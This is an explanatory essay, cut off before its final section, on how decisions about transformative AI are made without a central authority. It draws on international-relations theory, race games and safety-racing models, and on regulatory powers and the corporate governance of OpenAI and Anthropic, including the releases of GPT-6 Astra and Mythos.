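# How decisions about transformative AI are made without a central authority

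## What it means to decide without a central authority

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Any system whose use has such an effect on work, wealth and power counts, whatever its design. Several companies, chiefly in the United States and China, are trying to build it, and investors and governments influence how quickly they proceed.

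A central authority is an institution that can make and enforce a rule for everyone a decision concerns, so whether one exists depends on the decision. The US Congress could limit how fast developers in the United States advance AI and have courts and agencies enforce the limit, but it could not do the same for developers in China. Transformative AI would concern nearly everyone, and no institution can make and enforce a rule for everyone.

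### Three levels of missing authority

The lack of a central authority is clearest between states. No court or government can bind both the United States and China, so the two have to talk. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. After President Trump and President Xi met in November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that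 no written statement from the talks included that agreement ("SI", for superintelligence, is the US administration's term for AI). Either government could abandon the understanding, and no higher authority could enforce it. Trump does not want such an authority, and has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Within a country, by contrast, a body with the necessary power usually exists but may not have used it. At the start of December 2026, US states were writing their own AI rules because Congress had passed no comprehensive law, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July, it would also have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and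 incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, the most capable ones. It calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because one party will control Congress and the other the White House.

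Where there is no law, some actors can still limit what others do, even without authority over them. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A House committee backed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it. The White House had no vote in Utah and no federal law on the matter to invoke.

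No company in the AI industry can give orders to its rivals, and trade associations lobby for their members but do not govern them. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. He wrote that AI researchers would have to act quite differently from the "default path" in front of them. Wang has a say in what Meta does, but he can only try to persuade the people who run other laboratories.

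A law from Congress would close the gap for companies within its reach and leave the gap above states as it was. (Whether anyone should try to fill that one, with some kind of world-level institution, is a separate argument.)

### Anarchy, and what follows from it

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. States under anarchy trade, sign treaties and mostly keep the peace, and some are far stronger than others, so the term implies neither disorder nor equality.

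In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz described the structure of a political system by its ordering principle, the differences in function among its units and the distribution of capabilities among them. The ordering principle of world politics is anarchy, and states do not differ in function, so Waltz's explanation rests on anarchy and the distribution of power. With no authority above it to call on, each state must look after its own security, which Waltz called self-help. States that neglect their security suffer, and others learn from their example. This structure therefore produces competition even among governments that would rather not compete. Waltz compared the state system to a market, which also arises from the actions of units that each look out for themselves, so his reasoning extends readily to companies. A developer that slows down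 while its rivals do not may lose customers, staff and investment, whatever its managers believe about safety.

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, accepted that states live under anarchy but denied that self-help follows from it. He argued that a government cannot identify its friends from anarchy and the distribution of power alone. British missiles mean something different to the United States than Soviet missiles did, and American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are weaker neighbours. These differences come from how the states understand one another, which develops through their past dealings.

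Wendt described a range of possible systems without a central authority. In a competitive system, each state counts another's gain as its own loss, and joint action is nearly impossible. In an individualistic system, states care about their own gains and are indifferent to everyone else's. They can cooperate, but each is tempted to leave the work to others. In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all. The competitive and individualistic systems both fit what Waltz called self-help, but Wendt argued that anarchy itself does not rule out the cooperative one.

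Wendt's case is mostly conceptual. He accepted that the state system of his day was a competitive, self-help one but disputed the explanation. He also allowed that when states first meet, only self-regarding ones might survive, in which case Waltz's followers could be right to treat selfish interests as fixed. And a follower of Waltz can answer the missile example by saying that Britain and the United States were friends partly because both feared Soviet power. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, later granted that a theory no longer applies once its conditions change, and asked what sort of change would alter the international system that profoundly. The argument is still open, but Wendt does seem right on the narrower point that matters for AI, that the absence of an authority does not by itself determine whether rivals will race. That also depends on what each of them stands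 to gain or lose and how each regards the other.

### One decides, several agree, or no one does

When no one has authority over everyone, outcomes still emerge, sometimes because one actor decides for others. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule was meant to limit what those developers could do, but they had no vote on it.

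Sometimes several actors agree, as Trump and Xi did about human control of military decisions. Without an enforcer, such an agreement lasts only as long as each party prefers to keep it.

Sometimes no one decides the overall result. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. Each legislature chose its own statutes, but no one chose the combination that a company operating nationwide must follow. Keith reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complains of online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. CCIA has an interest in making the patchwork look bad, but the example shows how deliberate choices by separate legislatures can produce a result that none of them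 intended.

When actors fail to agree, they get the default outcome, which is whatever happens without a joint decision. If every developer goes as fast as it can by default, development will be fast when they fail to agree on a speed.

### Three games between two developers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out where separate choices lead. Its main tool here is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, because every actor may prefer another outcome that none of them can reach alone.

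In this example, two developers must each choose whether to pace or race. Pacing means limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up, while racing means developing AI as fast as possible whatever the rival does. The numbers below rank the results for each developer, with higher numbers being better. When only one developer races, its payoff is listed first.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
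|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3,3 | 3,3 | 3,3 |
| One races, the other paces | 4,0 | 2,0 | 4,1 |
| Both race | 1,1 | 1,1 | 0,0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival paces, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both paced. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and a promise to pace doesn't change that unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

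The assurance game differs only in the payoff for racing alone, which is just 2 because the developer shares the danger its speed creates. Now the best reply to pacing is pacing (3 against 2), and the best reply to racing is still racing (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both developers pace and one in which both race, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the same order of preferences through Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Although every hunter prefers the stag, one may still leave his post because he doubts his neighbour or thinks his neighbour doubts someone else, and voicing the doubt increases it.

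In the game of chicken, mutual racing is the worst result for both developers, who get 0 each. Each does best by doing the opposite of its rival, getting 1 if it paces while the rival races and 4 if it races while the rival paces. The equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which one developer races and the other paces. Each would rather be the one that races, so each has reason to look as if it will never slow down, and if neither does, both get 0.

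Trust in a rival affects a developer's best choice differently in the three games. Suppose a developer believes that its rival will pace with probability *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing is worth 3*p* on average and racing 3*p* + 1, so racing is better by one point however trustworthy the rival seems. In the assurance game, pacing is worth 3*p* and racing *p* + 1, so pacing is better once *p* exceeds one half. In chicken, pacing is worth 2*p* + 1 and racing 4*p*, so racing is better once *p* exceeds one half. Convincing a rival that one will pace therefore helps in the assurance game, but in chicken it encourages the rival to race at one's expense.

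In each of these very small games, two players choose once between two options, without talking. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy, and that better models of how agreements are enforced would explain cooperation better. This criticism applies to AI, because real developers choose repeatedly, watch each other and number more than two. Formal race models also add degrees of speed and risk. The small games still help distinguish situations that look alike from outside, since two developers racing as fast as they can could be in any of the three.

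### How dangerous each side thinks racing is

A developer can tell which game it is in by asking whether it would rather race or pace if its rival paced, and which it would prefer if its rival raced.

| | If the rival races, better to race | If the rival races, better to pace |
|---|---|---|
| **If the rival paces, better to race** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **If the rival paces, better to pace** | Assurance game | Pace in any case |

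Both answers depend on how dangerous the developer believes racing to be, so the same technology can produce any of four situations. A developer that thinks it can race alone in reasonable safety will want to be first. If it comes to think that its own speed could bring a catastrophe on itself as well, being first is worth less to it, and at some point it would rather pace if its rival does too, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If it instead thinks that one racer is tolerable but two would be ruinous, it is in a game of chicken. A developer frightened enough of any racing will pace whatever its rival does.

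Jervis stressed that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how bad it would be to come second, which in the games above is the payoff for pacing while the other side races. The lower a government or company thinks that payoff is, the harder it will find waiting to see what the other side does.

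Officials can also leave an option out. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army weighed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased the analysis. An AI developer that takes its rival's racing for granted makes the same omission. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, it compares a payoff of 1 for racing with 0 for holding back, and ignores the 3 that each could have had if both held back.

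As Wendt argued, how the rivals regard each other also matters, and the payoffs can show how much. Suppose each developer cares only about its lead, and values an outcome at its own payoff minus the other's. In the assurance game, mutual pacing and mutual racing are then both worth 0, racing alone 2 and pacing alone −2. Racing is better whatever the other does, so mutual pacing is no longer an equilibrium, even though the danger is the same. Suppose instead that each cares about the sum of the two payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual pacing is then worth 6, one developer racing alone 4 and mutual racing 2, so both will pace without anyone forcing them to. These are crude versions of Wendt's competitive and cooperative systems. Wendt noted that choice theorists might describe the difference as "interdependent utilities", but he argued that such attitudes form through the actors' dealings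 with each other, whereas game theory usually takes them as given.

Finally, the two developers may be playing different games. One may think racing alone is safe, which gives it the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, while the other thinks it is dangerous, which gives it the payoffs of the assurance game. The first developer races whatever the second does. The second would pace if the first did, but it can see that the first will race. Racing then gives it a payoff of 1 and pacing gives it 0, so it races too. One developer's low estimate of the danger is enough to make both race, even though both prefer mutual pacing.

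Such estimates differed widely in public statements in November 2026. Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" to watch, according to VOA. Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

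## Which companies, investors and governments can decide what

Trump, Wang and Ansari disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, but each one's estimate affects only the decisions he or she can make or influence. No single person or body makes all the decisions that matter. A developer decides whether to train a model, let its staff use it or sell access to it. It also decides whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy. Other companies decide whether to supply the chips and electricity.

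The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can block it by law | Who can obstruct it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | The developer's managers, under its board | The board; neither the US nor the EU requires a licence | Investors, chip makers and cloud companies, by refusing money or computing power; staff, by leaving |
| Use it internally | The developer's managers | The board or its safety committee | Staff, by refusing or leaving |
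| Release it | The developer's managers | The board or its safety committee; the European Commission, within the EU; the internet regulator, within China | Governments, by pressing for tests or delay; cloud companies, by declining to host it |
| Publish its weights | The developer's managers | The same bodies as for a release, but a recall cannot reach copies already made | Websites that host the files, until others have copied them |
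| Supply chips and power | Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers | The US Commerce Department, by refusing export licences; state and local authorities, by refusing permits | Suppliers with no capacity to spare |

Outsiders have the least say over how companies train AI models and use them internally, although internal use may matter as much as release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its AI capabilities about twice as fast as before. WVXU's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI tools in its own research. A company can therefore speed up the field's most sensitive work without releasing anything.

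Publishing a model's weights is the hardest decision to reverse. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can change the terms or switch the model off, but it has no such control over copies on other people's machines. Those machines are becoming more capable. Nvidia and Microsoft have announced a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters (Stanger, 2026, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*).

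Few companies can supply the most advanced chips, and in 2025 Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for the chips needed to build AI systems, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. Nvidia could in principle slow a developer by refusing to sell to it, but has little reason to, because it makes its money from selling chips. Politicians may have more reason to obstruct data centres. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) mentions newly elected Democrats who have promised to crack down on data centre construction.

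### Who can overrule whom inside a company

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint a chief executive to run the business. OpenAI and Anthropic departed from this arrangement by giving people their investors did not choose the power to put the company's mission ahead of profit.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people mission guardians and found only one earlier case, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its founders and staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because no one can dismiss them for poor judgment and a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity gives them no clear measure of success. They may therefore harm both investors and their own mission.

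When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence, because they wanted to end his sales. Their decision led to a dispute during which Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and in 2022 Unilever settled it by letting the licensee go on selling the ice cream in Israel permanently.

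### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors' only duty was to the mission of building safe artificial general intelligence that benefits everyone. OpenAI warned investors that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

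On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the chair. At noon the four other directors told Altman that they were dismissing him, and the board then announced that he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did.

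The directors had all the legal power they needed, and at first they resisted pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers to bring Altman back. On 19 November they appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues to lead a new AI research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had taken part in the dismissal, also signed. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to step down, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

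During the dispute, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of the board's duties, but if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft's offer would have let OpenAI's employees continue the same research at a company with no such mission. The directors would have been left in control of an organisation with almost no staff.

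TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out that employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened their valuable shares in OpenAI. Microsoft's offer to hire them all made their threat to leave believable.

The crisis is weaker evidence about what happens when a board tries to stop something unsafe. News reports linked Altman's dismissal to worries that he was commercialising products too quickly, but Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may have had other motives, including personal dislike. Their account of the results is better supported. Several researchers thought to care most about safety, including Sutskever, later left to start their own companies, and OpenAI may have become less safe.

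### Control of OpenAI and Anthropic now

OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025, partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing a cap on profits. OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control too, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it does much of its business, insisted that the nonprofit keep control.

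The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the for-profit company's directors, although it owned 26 per cent of the company when the structure took effect. Microsoft owned 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47 per cent. Holders of two thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can together remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of others and a stated public purpose. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's charter requires them to consider only the mission. The Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

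Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went to court to challenge its turn towards profit, but a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Fried and Reiter think a crisis like the one in 2023 could happen again, because the guardians still do not answer to investors. The employees could also defeat the guardians again, because nothing in the new structure stops employees from leaving for a rival.

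Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. WVXU reports that it raised $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from a private sale, but the buyers did not get control. Seven of Anthropic's founders hold, through their own company, a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The class sold to the public carries the other 49.9 per cent, and the founders hold some of those shares too. Strategic partners have no ordinary votes, and the shares reserved for employees carry votes only on limited matters. The founders decide by majority how to cast their company's vote, so any four of them can control that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Power at Anthropic is still spread more widely than at SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX's listing concentrated power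 in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. When it began in 2023, it chose one of five directors and was due to choose a majority as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to an Anthropic spokesperson in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. To do that, it would have to rely on the directors it had chosen, who also have duties to shareholders.

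The founders and shareholders can in turn dissolve the trust. Fried and Reiter, writing six months before the listing, described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of stockholders dismiss it. WVXU reports that dissolving the trust now requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders entitled to vote. Outside investors therefore cannot remove the trust without the founders, but it has less protection if the founders turn against it. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told WVXU that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces against the trustees and neutralise their power.

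They would have a financial reason to do so. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so a delay that lowered the share price would cost them a great deal. Investors also have influence without a majority of the votes, because they can refuse to provide cash. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic needs cash for more computing power, makes no profit and has $6.2 billion of debt.

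Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Its one prominent delay so far came in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told WVXU that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped, but that they had also felt they were ahead of their rivals at the time. Investors, staff and trustees have not yet faced a delay that would cause Anthropic to lose its lead.

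### What the law lets governments stop

The EU can restrict the release of a model more directly than any American authority. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

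These powers have two large gaps. First, a developer has to notify the Commission that a model will cross the threshold but doesn't need permission to train or release it, so the Commission may begin its work after the model is in use. Second, the Commission can protect only the EU market, since a developer that disliked its demands could stop offering the model there and continue elsewhere.

China's internet regulator reviews models before the public can use them, but Stanger writes that it negotiates the real terms in private with a few large companies.

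US states have gone further than Congress, mainly by requiring companies to disclose what they are doing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws and says that Anthropic supported them. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are one of the few ways a public authority learns anything about internal use. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports. Illinois adds independent audits. An auditor may find that a developer has broken its own safety plan, which would put the developer under public and legal pressure, but the developer does not need a clean audit to release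 a model.

No federal agency has a general power to license training or block a release. Amodei asks Congress to create such a power. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test large models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The law would apply to both his company and its competitors.

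For now, the federal government relies on an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under it, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, designates as "covered frontier models". Stanger reports that the benchmarks for choosing them are classified, and that officials circulated the detailed rules privately to a handful of companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, and will not publish them. The government can therefore examine a model and ask for changes, but the order gives it no veto. (Nor can outsiders see what it has asked for.)

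### Bargaining between governments and firms

Governments can influence companies in ways that have little to do with AI law. They are large customers, they license chip exports, and they have emergency powers. The US Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that presidents could make companies put national defence orders first. Such a power is more useful for obtaining a product than for keeping one off the market. Companies can also influence governments, because they have money to lobby and technology that governments want and cannot easily make themselves.

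The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested the government's power as a customer. Anthropic made its models available to defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through the contractor Palantir. In early 2026 it resisted letting the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February, and the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security", a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts.

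That was a severe penalty for refusing a customer's terms, but it did not ruin Anthropic. The Korea Times reports that investors valued the company at $2.01 trillion when trading began nine months later. The government may also have exceeded its powers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis for investors, includes a timeline that lists a 27 August ruling by a federal court in California that the designation was unlawful retaliation, though a single line in a timeline is weak evidence for the ruling. Anthropic, for its part, could refuse only the use of its own models, and the Pentagon remained free to look for another supplier.

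In April 2025, the Trump administration used its licensing power to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to Congress, courted allies in the White House and argued to Trump that the ban would hand China's market to domestic chip makers. Days after the two met in the Oval Office that July, the administration reversed its decision. Mukherjee (2025), in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*, notes that officials linked the reversal to a deal with China on rare earth magnets, while insiders credited Huang. The deal and Huang's lobbying may both have contributed.

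Trump said he had considered breaking up Nvidia to create more competition. His aides told him this would be harder than he expected, because rivals would need years to match Nvidia's chips. The government could hurt the company, but it had no other supplier of equal quality.

In November 2026 the bargaining extended to who would run Nvidia. Huang left as chief executive on 12 November after reports that he had had two extramarital affairs, one with a suspected Chinese spy. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) says the company ousted him, while The Korea Times says he resigned. Nvidia's shares fell, and on 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring him back. Trump then praised the decision and said the government had no reason to think Huang's return posed a national security risk.

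The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Trump had intervened to reinstate Huang because the market had dropped so far. CityNews reports only that Trump offered praise after the vote. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) quotes an Nvidia press release saying that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" before deciding, and had relied on it in judging the security risk. The release did not name Trump or any other official. The decision was the board's, but it also had to consider the continuing investigations of the company and its dependence on export licences. Directors in that position would be reluctant to appoint someone the government objected to, even if no official could forbid it.

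### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first warned on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its model GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

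Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "critical" level if, with little or no human guidance, it can either discover unknown flaws in secure software or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. The level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy. OpenAI wrote this rule and would also judge whether Astra met it. It did not write the framework to suit Astra, since it first published it in December 2023, long before the model existed.

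OpenAI said that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra before deployment. By 9 August, Altman had already said that OpenAI was working to make the model generally available, because it did not think it wise to "keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). The evaluations could have changed his mind, but OpenAI's public position was that it would find a way to release the model.

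On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release. The company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and set rules for everyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If OpenAI's systems flagged an action as risky, people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might have to review it before Astra continued. For developers who connected their own programs to Astra, the task would stop. Two days later OpenAI released the model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable one the company had broadly deployed.

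Altman and his managers could have held Astra back at any point. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could have overruled them and halted the release, even if it had been allowed under every threshold in the framework. If the committee had neglected its duties, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could in principle have stepped in, though four weeks is a short time to establish neglect and act on it. Investors had no veto, and even with two thirds of the votes outside the Foundation, they could have removed only a third of the directors. OpenAI's employees could have threatened to leave, as they did in 2023, which might have worked better than any formal objection from shareholders.

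The US government could have asked for more time, and OpenAI would have had to consider the consequences of refusing a government that regulates it, buys from it and could oppose it. The executive order would have supported such a request, since its 30 days of early access are longer than the time between OpenAI's warning and the release. But the order is voluntary. The European Commission had stronger legal powers, but had held them for only five days when OpenAI issued its warning and could have restricted Astra only within the EU.

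As far as the public record shows, OpenAI itself chose the limits on Astra. It set the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, designed the safeguards and judged them good enough. Outside testers could inform those judgments, and officials may have influenced them in private, but neither group had the authority to make them.

A few months earlier, Anthropic had instead offered Mythos to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that a single private firm made so large a decision without public deliberation. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards, and kept the original Mythos for selected partners.

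## Why competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how long to hold back Astra and Mythos. The speed of AI development therefore depends heavily on what managers at such companies expect to gain or lose by waiting.

A developer that delays releasing a model also delays the revenue from it, and may lose customers to a rival in the meantime. It can lose prestige too, since only one company can be the first to reach a milestone. And some developers fear what a rival would do with the technology. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, sums up the usual argument against stopping as "if we don't build it, then they will". A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can conclude that racing is the responsible choice, and its rivals can reason the same way.

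The risk of catastrophe is a reason to wait, but a developer that considers only its own interests gives it too little weight, because a catastrophe caused by its model would also harm its rivals and everyone else. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it, such as smoke from a factory. The hazard externality is the catastrophe risk that one developer's speed imposes on others. Because each developer ignores this risk to others, developers can each make a sensible choice for themselves and still collectively go faster than any of them would like.

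### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a given level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster, however careful the other teams were.

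A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how bad losing is for a team, so it can represent lost profit and prestige as well as fear of what the rival would do.

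Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable both are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, since it gets 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore prefers to cut its safety and win whenever

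*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. It doesn't choose a higher level because the follower would then gain by undercutting it. If the leader began with complete safety, the follower could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.8. The leader could then drop to just below 1, and the two could keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.25. The follower would then need a safety level below 0.05 to win, and winning would be worth less than 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.05 (0.25 × 0.2),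 so the follower has no reason to go further.

This leaves both teams worse off than if the follower had let the leader finish with complete safety. The leader's expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 1, and the follower's is 0.05 instead of 0.2.

Enmity also has a large effect in the formula. If enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the same lead would support a safety level of 0.5, and at 0.2 it would support complete safety. If the teams were level, they would take no precautions at all. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos fits the model in one respect, since the founders reportedly felt ahead of their rivals when they made it, but a single case can't show that the lead was the reason.

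### More teams and more information

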